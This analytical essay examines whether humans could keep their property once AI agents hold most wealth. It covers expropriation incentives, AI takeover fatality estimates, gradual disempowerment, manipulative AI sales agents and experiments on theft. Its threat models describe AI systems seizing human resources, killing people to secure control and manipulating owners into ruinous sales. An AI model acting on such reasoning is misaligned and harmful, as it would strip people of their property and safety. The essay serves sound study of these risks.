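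Whether agents would ask for a 2.6 percent raise depends on how much they save. Suppose an agent saves 30 out of every 100 units for twenty years, and now sees a 1 percent yearly risk of losing its savings. It would have to save almost 37 to expect the same amount at the end, so its wage would have to rise by nearly 7 percent, more than enough to deter the robbery. With a yearly risk of only 0.1 percent, it would need about 0.6 percent more, and the robbery would still be profitable. The robbery stops being profitable at a yearly risk of a little over 0.4 percent, which is small, so wages could protect Ruth even if the precedent effect were modest.

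An agent with no savings, however, has nothing to lose and no reason to ask for higher wages. This is a problem for Assadi, because he also suggests that developers could train AI agents to hand over most of their wages. The better that training works, the less the agents own and the weaker this deterrent becomes. A single firm that robs Ruth may also gain more than it loses, because its competitors pay most of the extra wages.

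Firms that mix humans and AI agents might make it harder to rob the humans without also hurting AI agents. Assadi expects a long period in which AI systems outperform people at some tasks and fail at others, so the two work together in the same organizations. He thinks expropriation is more likely if a powerful, sharply separate society of AI agents suddenly encounters human society. If many kinds of AI agents join mixed organizations gradually, it becomes harder to say who is on which side. Grace hopes for the same effect.

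But even when people and AI agents work together in a firm, its share register can still list them separately. If humans own 40 percent of a company and AI agents own 60 percent, cancelling the human shares raises the AI agents' stake to 100 percent, so the AI shareholders gain and have no reason to object.

Debts and contracts give owners a more direct stake in each other's property. If Ruth borrows $400,000 from an AI-run bank and pledges shares worth $1 million, the bank could lose its security when a legislature cancels her shares, so it would have a reason to oppose the law. The legislature could remove that reason by repaying the bank $400,000 and taking the other $600,000 from Ruth.

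## Whether small holdings are left alone

Even if cancelling human titles would frighten hardly any AI owners, Ruth might keep her house because it isn't worth taking. If AI agents' wealth grows much faster than humans', everything humans own could become a tiny part of the total. Agents who already owned nearly everything else might not bother to seize it.

The rule that a taker holds back if *q* × *L* (the chance that others see a breach, times what the taker then loses) is greater than the immediate gain *g* gives this argument some support. In the economy of 1,000 units, where *L* is 950, a coalition of nearly all the AI agents leaves humans' 10 units alone if *q* is above 1.05 percent. If humans own only 0.1 units and nothing else changes, *q* has to be above

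0.1 / 950 ≈ 0.0105 percent,

or about one chance in 9,500.

But *q* might also fall, because AI owners may care less about the robbery of such a small group, or hardly notice it. Suppose *q* is 2 percent when humans own 10 units. The coalition then holds back, because robbing them would gain it 10 but carry an expected loss of 19. The table shows what happens when human wealth falls to 0.1, for different changes in *q*.

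| How *q* changes | *q* when humans own 0.1 | Expected loss from taking | Gain from taking | Does the coalition hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 2% | 19 | 0.1 | Yes |
| It falls with the square root of human wealth | 0.2% | 1.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| It falls in proportion to human wealth | 0.02% | 0.19 | 0.1 | Yes |
| It falls with the square of human wealth | 0.0002% | 0.0019 | 0.1 | No |

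In the third row, becoming poorer doesn't change how safe humans are, because the expected loss is always 1.9 times the gain. In the last row, humans lose their protection once they own less than about 5.3 units.

A small theft could also be more alarming than a large one. A firm that breaks the law for 10 units may have given in to an unusual temptation, but a firm that breaks it for 0.1 would presumably do so for almost anything. This would raise *q* as human wealth fell, but only if AI owners don't see humans as a separate case.

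### What it costs to seize something

Taking property also costs something even if nobody objects. Someone has to find the assets, remove the owners and put the assets to a new use. If this costs a fixed amount *c*, taking pays only if

g > c + q × L

Suppose *c* is 0.5 and *q* is zero. Seizing 10 units brings in 9.5, but seizing 0.1 units loses 0.4, so humans who hold only 0.1 units are safe even though nobody cares what happens to them. A fixed cost protects a holding by itself only if it is larger than everything the taker would gain. It changes little for bigger holdings. With *c* at 0.5, the coalition leaves 10 units alone if *q* is above 1 percent, compared with 1.05 percent if there were no fixed cost.

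The safety of small holdings also depends on whether the taker pays once or for each owner. Suppose eight billion people own $10,000 each, and evicting a person costs $20,000. Evicting them one at a time would lose money. But if a legislature could cancel all their shares for $1 billion, the cost would be 12.5 cents a person. So a small value protects Ruth's house better than it protects her shares, though cheap robots would make evictions less expensive too.

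Leaving humans alone may also cost AI agents something, since they might have to run courts slow enough for people to follow, keep the air breathable and design power lines around people's homes. If this costs 0.01 units a year, ending it is worth 0.19 units today at a discount factor of 0.95, almost twice the 0.1 units that humans own. Ruth could then lose her house because respecting her title costs the agents more than the house is worth.

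People might discourage seizure by fighting back. In the AXRP interview with Assadi, Filan pointed out that the more valuable AI agents' property is, the easier it is for humans to destroy something valuable. In the economy of 1,000 units, people who destroyed 0.02 percent of the total would cause a loss of 0.2 units, twice the value of everything they owned. Filan added that AI agents might be far better at security.

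People's power to do damage could provoke an attack instead of preventing one. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us* that people who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another that threatens the first. He thinks the first would probably find it easier to get rid of people than to protect all its infrastructure against whatever they built next. This motive doesn't depend on how much people own, so an AI agent that feared a rival might take humans' computers and chip factories first, even if they were worth very little to it.

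### The sunlight argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, rejects the idea that owning little makes anyone safe. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (MIRI, 2024), he responds to people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources.

Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a structure that collects its light. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't leave the gap just because the loss is small, as Arnault wouldn't send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it.

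Yudkowsky argues that trade wouldn't protect small human holdings either. You can't count on selling the billionaire Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77 if he can buy one for less elsewhere, and a superintelligence could probably make better use of Earth's sunlight than humans do. He also doesn't expect every superintelligence to stop acquiring resources once it has enough, because if an AI company built one that escaped into the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

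Yudkowsky is right that a share's small size is not in itself a reason to spare it. If *q* and *c* are both zero, taking it is worthwhile however small the gain. But if there is any reason for restraint, that reason is much more likely to be enough when the share is small. In the economy of 1,000 units, 4.5 parts in ten billion is 0.00000045 units. With *L* at 950, a coalition would leave that share alone if it saw even a one-in-two-billion chance that taking it would destroy trust among AI owners. His argument therefore applies best to a superintelligence that has nothing to fear from other owners, or to a group of superintelligences that feels certain no other owner will object.

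One reader of the essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* objected that humans would be asking to keep something they already have rather than asking for a gift. The reader imagined a founder whose company made $77 a year until Bernard Arnault took it over and expanded it to make $170 billion a year. If the founder then asked for a pension of $77 a year to avoid starving, the reader thought Arnault would probably agree, but admitted that a superintelligence might not.

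How much Ruth relies on gifts from AI agents depends on the asset. They can leave her house alone by doing nothing. Her dividends are more like a gift, because an AI-run company has to keep sending her money and may get nothing in return. Sunlight falls in between, because it reaches Earth today without anyone's help, but the builders of a shell around the Sun would have to design a gap for it. If they left no gap, Earth would go dark and freeze, even though Ruth would still legally own her house.

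### Slight concern for humans

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks that superintelligences might care about people a little, and that this would be enough because sparing them would take so few resources. His main evidence is that humans, the one intelligent species we can observe, would devote more than a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures they live alongside. He also argues that an AI with many different preferences would probably have at least a few kind ones. Even so, he puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50 percent.

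Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which describes itself as speculative and low-effort, estimates how cheap sparing people would be. It considers AI systems that have seized nearly all power and are expanding industry as fast as they can. Keeping people alive would probably delay them by less than a month and cost less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Slight concern might still not save people if

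- the AI systems are so impatient that a month's delay matters a great deal to them,
- several of them are racing for resources and can't agree to slow down, or
- sparing humans is such a low priority that they never get around to it.

In its notes on AI takeover, Redwood Research guesses that there is an 85 percent chance that AI systems would care at least slightly about people, and a 20 percent chance that this wouldn't be enough to protect them. Together, these give roughly a 70 percent chance that AI systems would care enough. Redwood also estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, partly because AI systems might kill many people to gain control.

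These guesses are about survival, and Ruth could survive without keeping any property. Redwood Research points out that an AI with only slight concern for people might keep them alive in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. Someone who rescues a stray dog may care about it very much without thinking it owns the yard where it lived. Slight concern is a better reason to expect that Ruth would be fed than that she would keep her property.

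Readers of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* raised other problems. One said that an AI might care about humans, but not enough to spare them. It might pay $1 to save you but refuse to give up the value of dismantling Earth, or to pay for an artificial habitat once Earth was gone. Another asked why an AI with a tiny preference for helping weak creatures wouldn't have an equally tiny one for exercising power over them. A third thought Christiano's side was singling out humans unfairly, since other species and outdated AI systems could ask for the same favor. Humans did make the first AI systems, but the two sides disagree about whether an AI would care about that.

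### Property that is in the way

The argument that small holdings will be left alone is based on their market value, but AI agents may want some of them for other reasons. Assadi expects that humans could still own land, data companies and companies that supply computing power. If AI agents needed more of these to grow, the owners could hold up plans worth far more than the property.

Suppose a coalition of AI agents wants to build a power network across land that belongs to humans. All human property together has a market value of 0.1 units, but the coalition loses 20 units for each year the network is delayed. If the owners refuse to sell and would delay it by a year, the coalition gains 20 units by taking the land, not 0.1. The coalition then leaves the owners alone only if *q* is above 2.1 percent, twice the threshold when humans owned 10 units.

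Earth's location could make AI agents want the resources on and around it sooner than resources elsewhere. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and that the next star is about 4.25 light-years away. An AI agent that wanted a lot of energy soon would have to get it near Earth. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay added that more energy early on would let AI systems send out more probes and reach more distant stars before the expansion of the universe put those stars out of range. Redwood Research estimates that patient AI systems would still lose very little by waiting a month. But if several were racing, a month's delay could decide which of them got the most resources.

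Market prices sometimes show how much others want a small holding. If many AI agents wanted Ruth's land, they would bid up its price, and her share of total wealth would rise. Prices are less reliable when she won't sell at any offer, or when a project needs hundreds of neighboring plots and each owner can block it by refusing to sell. In the past, small groups have lost land that others wanted.

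AI agents could also afford to pay ten times the market price for everything humans owned, which would cost them just 1 unit out of 1,000. Buying out willing owners could therefore be safer than robbing them, and a legislature could force the rest to sell at a similar price. Ruth would lose her home but keep her wealth. If AI agents bought everyone's property, though, people might have plenty of money but nowhere to live.

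### Who gets the gain

A small share of total wealth can also be a large gain for one firm. Suppose 5,000 equal firms owned by AI agents hold nearly all of the 1,000 units, so each has about 0.2. Seizing humans' 0.1 units and dividing them equally would make each firm about 0.01 percent richer, but a single firm that took all 0.1 units would become about 50 percent richer.

If the robbery destroys trust throughout the economy, the 5,000 firms lose 950 in total, or 0.19 each. A firm acting alone therefore gains from the robbery if *q* is below about 53 percent, but the group as a whole gains only if *q* is below about 0.01 percent.

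The small value of human property protects it much better against AI agents as a whole than against a single firm. Taking it would add very little to what the agents own together, but it could add a lot to what one firm owns.

If 0.1 units are too little to be worth stealing, the other firms may also not bother to punish a firm that steals them. Police forces often spend little time on stolen bicycles, partly because an investigation would cost more than the bicycle. If punishing the firm cost the others 0.2 units, they might let it keep what it took, unless they feared it would rob them next.

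## How owners can lose assets while the law stands

Other owners would have reason to react if a firm stole Ruth's house or a legislature cancelled her title, but not if she faced a higher property tax or an expensive new filing rule. She could lose most of what she owns through measures like these. Because they are all legal and many also apply to AI owners, few AI agents would fear being next. This is the strongest form of the pessimistic case because it doesn't require anyone to rob Ruth or even dislike her.

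### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for society as a whole. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because both depend on human work. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent, so people do most of the producing and buying. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, and soldiers can refuse orders. Past regimes seized property and revoked rights, but they still needed people, which limited how badly they could treat them.

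Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. Ruth might spend decades in relative disempowerment, with a larger portfolio every year, before she had trouble paying for food.

The historical claim is hard to test, because governments that treated their people well also needed them. The closest thing to a test is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or other rents instead of its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that such states are more independent of their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. In Saudi Arabia and Oman, oil money also pays for public jobs, schools and hospitals. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin,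 Wu and Barez, 2026) is therefore wrong to include these two countries with Venezuela when it claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. The Gulf states suggest that a government may support people whose taxes it doesn't need while giving them little say. But these states still rely on human officials and soldiers, unlike a government staffed by AI agents.

### Taxes

Irwin and colleagues use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

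(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1, the limit is 37.5 percent of GDP when workers receive 60 percent of income, and below 5 percent when they receive 5 percent. In the second case, the government would have to rely mainly on taxes from AI-run companies and would lose little revenue by neglecting its citizens.

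Irwin and colleagues therefore want governments to pass new taxes while they still have an incentive to. They propose a surcharge on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, which each country would collect on customers' use of the models within its borders. But a later government could keep the tax and stop spending the money on people. Irwin and colleagues also set aside the stage in which AGI both produces and consumes most resources, because only the most extreme forecasts include it, though Ruth's situation is close to that stage.

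A tax can take nearly all of an asset's income without changing who owns it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a capital tax close to 100 percent, under which a narrow group still owns the capital but everyone shares the proceeds. Ruth might gain if her government payment exceeded her lost dividends. But she would have exchanged a property claim for a payment the government could cut.

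*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that capital owners would have reason to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than the economy. If the economy grew 10 percent a year and the payment grew 5 percent, the payment would never fall, but after fifty years it would be only about a tenth of its original size relative to the economy.

Some owners can avoid taxes more easily than others. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) notes that companies escape corporate income taxes by shifting profits and intellectual property between countries. Ruth can't move her house abroad, so a government short of money might find her easier to tax than an AI-run company.

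### Redefined rights, forced sales and fees

A legislature can also remove the rights that make up ownership one at a time. It could decide that owning land no longer includes owning the water beneath it, or that shareholders may vote only if they respond to a proposal within a minute.

Such changes might not need a legislature. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to help draft and interpret laws, and perhaps to decide cases, until people can't follow the rules without AI help. Thousands of small rulings could then change what ownership means, with no single bill for Ruth to oppose. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, described a further danger in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with a podcast. He imagines a society that dismisses demands for human privileges as "speciesist" and makes it illegal in practice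 to campaign for them.

Compulsory purchase can leave an owner short even when the government pays and no one cheats, because prices can rise before the money arrives. Suppose an official values Ruth's house at $1 million, land prices rise 30 percent a year, and the money arrives two years later. By then, a similar house costs $1.69 million. If the government had an equivalent plot elsewhere to give her, that would protect her better than cash.

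Fixed fees hurt small owners most. Suppose a new law requires every shareholder to hire an AI auditor for $5,000 a year. If Ruth receives $50,000 in dividends, the auditor costs her 10% of that income. An AI owner with $50 million in dividends pays 0.01%. The law applies equally to both owners, so its generality doesn't protect Ruth, and the AI owner has no reason to see the law as a warning.

### Land and energy

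Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems may outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If an owner's income grows 9 percent a year while the price of energy rises 12 percent a year, the owner can buy only half as much energy after about 25 years. Companies might also stop making things that only humans need once humans account for very little of total spending. Entertainment and medical research could be cheap and plentiful while food and heating became hard to afford.

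Rising land prices hurt Ruth less than they would hurt a tenant, because her house gains value too. But her property tax can rise with that value until she has to sell. Duvenaud points out that people already defend property taxes for pushing old people out of houses larger than they need. He pictures a family living quietly on an acre of land until others come to see them as "criminally decadent", since the same land and energy could support millions of digital minds. If Ruth had to sell such land for $100 million, how much the money helped her would depend on the price of land elsewhere.

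The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that people would surely have secured some part of the Earth for themselves by then. Duvenaud asked who could promise them that. He compared humans to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A unified government could protect the jungle, but if the city grows one house at a time, somebody always wants the next plot. He therefore thinks stable good outcomes require strong global coordination, which could also lock in a bad outcome.

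Wiblin replied that AI may make such coordination easier, through enforcers much like the treaty bots Assadi considers. Duvenaud agreed, and said the question is whether people will still have influence when this becomes possible. He admitted that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep some small rent forever. His argument shows that their position would be fragile, but not that they would lose it.

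### Sales that owners agree to

The law usually treats a sale as ending a property claim, not violating it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might learn to override human judgment reliably. An AI sales agent with information about Ruth's fears and habits could persuade her to exchange her shares for an annuity that soon loses its value. She would have no case if it only chose the right moment and words. If it lied, she might have a case for fraud, but she would have to discover the lie and prove it.

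A worker who makes a bad investment can earn the money back. Duvenaud notes that people who can't sell their labor have only their capital, and it is hard to see how they would recover if they lost it. If one owner in a hundred makes a ruinous sale each year, about 40 percent will have made one within fifty years, and few of them will ever own much again.

Ruth could have her own AI adviser, and Duvenaud calls good AI advice the biggest reason for hope. But he doubts that governments and companies would let everyone have an adviser that was wholly on their side, since it could also help them organize an effective protest. A weaker version for the public might still spot a bad annuity. Nobody knows whether it could protect her from the best AI salesmen, because that depends on whether persuading people turns out to be easier than detecting manipulation.

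### Wealth that leaks to new owners

Ruth's share of wealth can shrink even if she never pays an unfair fee or makes a bad sale. When an economy changes quickly, much of the growth comes from new kinds of business, and the people who own the old assets don't know what the new ones are worth. An AI-run firm that rents Ruth's land knows far better than she does what it can earn there, so it can usually keep part of the gain. To prevent this, human owners would have to charge every AI agent the most it was willing to pay. If AI agents can own property, they can invest what they keep, and their share then grows by itself. If they can't, managers may still divert some of the gain from shareholders.

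Suppose humans own everything at first, and 1 percent of their holdings passes to new owners in each round of growth. Their share is then

- 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent after 100 rounds, and
- 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 percent after 500.

If a round lasts a year, this takes centuries. If AI agents speed up the economy so much that a round lasts a month, 500 rounds take about 42 years.

But humans also get richer. If total wealth grows 10 percent a round, their own wealth grows by

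1.10 × 0.99 − 1 = 8.9 percent.

After 100 rounds they have about 5,000 times what they started with. This is dilution and not expropriation.

The result depends heavily on which wealth leaks. In the calculation above, new owners gain 1 percent of everything humans hold, including their old assets. If humans keep their old assets and only part of the new wealth leaks, a 1 percent leak does much less damage. The table assumes total wealth grows 10 percent a round.

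| What passes to new owners each round | Human share after 100 rounds | Human share after 500 rounds | Growth of human wealth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of all human wealth | 37% | 0.7% | 8.9% |
| 1% of the growth on human wealth | 91% | 63% | 9.9% |
| 10% of the growth | 40% | 1% | 9% |
| 50% of the growth | 1% | Less than a billionth | 5% |

If only 1 percent of growth leaked away from human owners, humans would remain the majority owners for a very long time, but that seems too optimistic. England's landed aristocracy, which Duvenaud uses as a comparison, had money and political connections but missed most of the wealth that the Industrial Revolution created. A leak of 10 percent or more seems more plausible, and it would eventually make the human share tiny.

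Ruth can live well on a tiny share of a huge economy, but she may not be able to defend that share. Suppose humans and AI owners each spend 1 percent of their wealth on lobbying over a new tax, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the spending. Humans would win 37 percent of the time if they owned 37 percent of all wealth, but only 0.7 percent of the time if they owned 0.7 percent, however rich they had become in absolute terms. A shrinking human share of wealth could therefore make high taxes and redefined rights more likely later. Votes could make up for this if elections still decided policy and AI agents couldn't outvote people.

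### Index funds and public support

One way to guard against this loss is to own a little of everything. An investor who had held shares in every company in both the old and new economies wouldn't have needed to guess which would succeed. Ruth could buy an index fund, which holds many companies in proportion to their market value and adds new ones as they grow.

Such a fund can hold only what is for sale. Duvenaud complained in August 2025 that ordinary people couldn't invest directly in Anthropic or xAI because both were private. AI-run firms may also need so little outside money that they never sell shares. A government could partly fix this by claiming a fixed stake in every new firm for a fund like the one Trammell and Ho describe, but then Ruth would depend on the government again.

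Ruth also has to live on her investments. Suppose she and an AI agent start with equal wealth and both earn 10 percent a year. The agent reinvests everything, while Ruth spends 4 percent of her wealth each year. After fifty years she has about 18 times her starting wealth, but only 16 percent as much as the agent. So even a perfect index would not stop dilution if humans spent a larger share of their returns than AI agents did.

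Human ownership at least gives money a lawful way to reach people. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends corporations run by AI systems and owned by humans against the objection that they would speed up gradual disempowerment. It replies that the returns from automation will go somewhere in any case, and suggests that governments could target redistribution at people who lose their jobs.

In an AI economy, public support for people who don't work would take a much smaller share of total income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could prosper this way, but they object that it moves the problem from the economy to the state, because the government gains leverage over citizens who live on public money. If the government stops sharing its revenue, citizens can't pressure it by withholding taxes, because it no longer needs their taxes.

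Duvenaud adds that people whose only income was a government payment would have strong reasons to become full-time activists for larger payments to their own group. That could make politics so unstable that governments tried to reduce citizens' influence. The payments would also require rules about who qualifies. If families could have as many children as they liked, or digital copies of people counted as people, the cost could grow without limit unless the government decided whose existence to pay for.

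Because of these problems, Ruth would be safer with several sources of income than with one, though they don't mean that public support would end. A future legislature might cut her basic income or tax her dividends, but doing both would be harder, though not impossible.

### Spreading the shares widely

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom favors building on ordinary property law over inventing a new system. In his plan, one or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world would buy their shares. The host government would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalize the companies or impose confiscatory taxes. The companies would spread their data centers across several countries. If the host government broke its promise, other governments could seize the data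 centers on their territory. Bostrom also mentions technical arrangements that might let several parties jointly disable important hardware remotely.

Bostrom expects AGI companies to be more tempting targets for governments than defense contractors are. They may make enormous profits while employing few people, and voters may blame them for lost jobs. If politicians, rich investors and foreign governments all hold shares, each has a personal reason to defend the companies' property rights. Ruth benefits because the rule that protects powerful shareholders also protects her. This is Assadi's idea of a shared law, except that the owners who enforce it are humans and human governments.

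The plan wouldn't make ownership equal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything, Bostrom estimates global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. He compares this with 0.96 for an AI project that belonged equally to all Americans and nobody else. In his example, some shares also carry 1,000 votes and others carry one. If 1 percent of shares carried 1,000 votes and the rest were one-vote shares like Ruth's, the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would outvote everyone else by about ten to one.

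Bostrom thinks a very small stake might be enough if AI created astronomical wealth. He calculates that if one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 percent of them, every living human could have ten solar systems. He adds that this wealth might not appear, that generous people might not stay generous, and that some people want more than others have, not just enough. A legal share would reassure such people more than the hope of charity would.

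According to *Open Global Investment Comparisons and Critique*, Bostrom accepts higher taxes on the winners but says that rates near 100 percent would be incompatible with the proposal. That leaves a wide range in which a legislature could raise taxes step by step, with each increase looking much like the one before.

In the preface to a later version, Bostrom calls the plan "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction. He intends it mainly for the period before full superintelligence. Its protection is plausible then because human investors and governments still have power and would lose money if the host country seized the companies. Once AI agents hold most of the wealth and run the governments, human shareholders can't protect one another in the same way. Ruth's shares would then be safe only if the AI agents relied on the same rules or never found a convenient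 time to change them.

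## Experiments with people and with AI agents

If a firm or a legislature tried to take Ruth's property, her protection would depend largely on other owners who lose nothing from the taking. Economists have put people in the position of those other owners in laboratory experiments, usually with students playing for small sums. Researchers have also begun to ask AI agents what laws they would write for themselves.

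### Property without police

Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson's *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (2010) studied an economy in which people could specialize, trade and freely take one another's goods. *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2023), by a contributor to this line of research, describes the basic game. Players make red and blue goods, and when time runs out they earn cash for the goods in their own house. Nobody enforces ownership, so a player can move a neighbor's goods into his own house and keep them.

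Some groups came to respect property anyway. According to Kimbrough and colleagues, this happened when players organized themselves, saw what they could gain from trade, persuaded the others that everyone would do better without theft, and showed by their actions that they meant it. Like the philosopher David Hume, they conclude that property is a convention. This is good evidence for Assadi's claim that secure property can be a focal point. But unlike Ruth, the players who left one another's goods alone could all make something the others wanted.

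In some versions of the game, players could protect their goods by private means, and on average this made results worse. In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, Smith, Skarbek and Wilson gave people a commodity that they could use to earn money, plunder others or guard against plunder. Letting people form groups and pool what they had did not lead to more cooperation, and it may have led to more conflict. An association of human owners that hired AI guards might therefore provoke as many fights as it prevented, even if the guards were loyal.

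In an experiment by the economists John Duffy and Kim, some players chose to produce and others to prey on them when there was no government, roughly as theory predicted. Predation stopped once a government agent joined the game, though producers still had to devote much of their time to defense. But the experimenters had told this agent to maximize what the producers consumed. Nobody can give a government of AI agents its goal in this way, and a government that protected producers would have no instructions about Ruth.

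Insecure property can also do lasting damage, which affects how much AI agents would lose by robbing humans. In an earlier experiment, described in *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson placed people in three separate villages that had to trade with one another to get a good available only abroad. People with a history of unenforced property rights were worse at building the personal relationships that this trade required. Ruth would be safer if AI owners also recovered slowly, because they would then lose more from a robbery. But the players had experienced insecure property themselves, whereas AI owners who only watched humans lose their property might recover at once or suffer no damage at all.

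Competition among the strong could help Ruth too. *Competition or Collusion*, by the economist Bart Wilson and his coauthors, describes an experiment in which some players were elites who could take tribute from others, the peasants. Elites became much more violent toward one another when they had greater access to the peasants, but took markedly more tribute when access was limited. Patel's thousands of competing firms might therefore take less from humans than a few firms that had divided the humans among themselves, but the humans would then be living amid fighting between the firms.

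Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, gave people money to spend on producing or fighting, to test Hirshleifer's idea that poorer rivals often catch up because they fight harder. A later catalogue of the data lists 24 experiments and 279 participants. The results support the idea, which is encouraging for people whose only disadvantage is having less money, but offers little reassurance for Ruth, whose effort is ineffective however much money she has.

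### Bystanders who profit from a theft

Unlike these games, the experiment in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) tests whether a bystander would give up money to defend somebody else. It uses Weingast's game of a ruler and two groups, with one person playing the ruler and one playing each group. The ruler gives the bystander a share of anything taken from the victim. A challenge costs each challenger 1 and, as in Weingast's model, succeeds only if both the victim and the bystander challenge. The table shows what each player earns in one period.

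| What happens | Leader | Victim | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader takes nothing | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| The leader takes, and nobody challenges | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Only the victim challenges | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Only the bystander challenges | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Both challenge | 0 | 7 | 7 |

A successful theft costs the victim 6 units, of which 2 go to the leader, 1 goes to the bystander and 3 are lost. A bystander who cares only about money in that period does not challenge, since she earns 9 units by doing nothing, 8 if she challenges alone and 7 if the challenge succeeds.

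She may have no reason to help in the long run either. She would earn 8 every period if the leader stopped taking altogether, but she earns 9 while someone else is the victim. If she expects to be the victim in a fraction *f* of periods, her average earnings are 9 − 7*f*, so she would prefer a world without theft only if *f* were above 1/7. An AI owner would put *f* at zero if it felt sure that nobody would ever treat it like a human.

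The leader earns 8 from taking if it works, nothing if it fails, and 6 from leaving the others alone. Within a single period, taking therefore has the higher expected payoff as long as the chance of defeat is below 25 percent.

Cason and Mui analyzed the choices of 522 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. The instructions used neutral words, so leaders chose an "earnings square" and the others chose X or Y. Most sessions ran for about fifty periods. Some people met a new group each period, while others stayed with the same group for a while. In half of these arrangements, the victim and the bystander could first send each other a private, nonbinding message saying whether they intended to challenge.

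The results after the first twenty periods were these:

| How long a group stayed together | Leaders took (no messages) | Leaders took (messages) | Thefts defeated (no messages) | Thefts defeated (messages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight periods | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Until a die ended it, eight periods on average | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
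| Fifty periods | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Victims usually lost. The average share of thefts that were defeated exceeded 25 percent in only one of the eight arrangements, and only slightly. That arrangement had messages and an uncertain end. In the other seven, a typical theft was profitable.

Some bystanders did help, even though it cost them money. They challenged about 10 to 30 percent of the time, depending on the arrangement, compared with about 30 to 60 percent for victims. Many people evidently dislike watching a theft enough to pay to stop it. Participants at Purdue took home about $25 to $40 each, so a unit was worth something like ten cents, and most bystanders were unwilling to spend even ten or twenty cents to help a stranger. With a house or a fortune at stake, bystanders might be more indignant, but they would also be more tempted to stay out.

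Under Weingast's theory, players with these payoffs can sustain a world without theft if their discount factor is above 1/4. In the groups that ended by a die roll, each period had a 7/8 chance of leading to another, well above that threshold. Without messages, leaders still stole nearly 88 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate in groups that met only once. A model can therefore be right that restraint is possible even if most people continue to steal.

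Groups under the same rules also developed very different conventions. Among people who could exchange messages and stayed together for fifty periods, leaders chose to take 10 percent of the time in one session and 94 percent in another. We would expect such differences if Ruth's safety depended on which of several stable habits AI agents happened to develop.

### How leaders divide their opponents

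A leader could also take from both of the others at once. In the first ten periods, the two victims defeated 69 percent of these attempts, since neither had anything to gain by staying out. Leaders learned from this, and afterwards more than 95 percent of thefts had a single victim. The other owner usually didn't help a single victim resist, which is the exception that Grace and Assadi worry about.

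Leaders punished bystanders who challenged a theft. Cason and Mui looked at groups that played for eight periods and whose leader kept taking for most of that time. In nine of these groups, only the bystander had challenged the first theft, and in eight of the nine the leader made that bystander the next victim. Weingast had treated repeated play as an opportunity for citizens to reward each other's help, but it also lets the leader retaliate against those who resisted.

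To test how much this mattered, Cason and Mui shuffled the labels of the two weaker players every period in some groups, so the leader couldn't tell which had been the bystander. Bystanders then challenged 30.2 percent of the time instead of 12.8 percent, and the share of thefts defeated rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent. AI owners might also be more willing to defend Ruth if they could do it anonymously, for example by a secret vote. A strong agent that could see how each of them voted could use that information to deter them from defending her.

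Resistance was still sometimes worth the risk. In thirty of the eight-period groups, the leader attempted at least one theft but later stopped, and in twenty-six of those groups the bystander had challenged the leader. Most challenges came early, and after a few rounds either the leader had stopped trying to take or the other players had stopped resisting.

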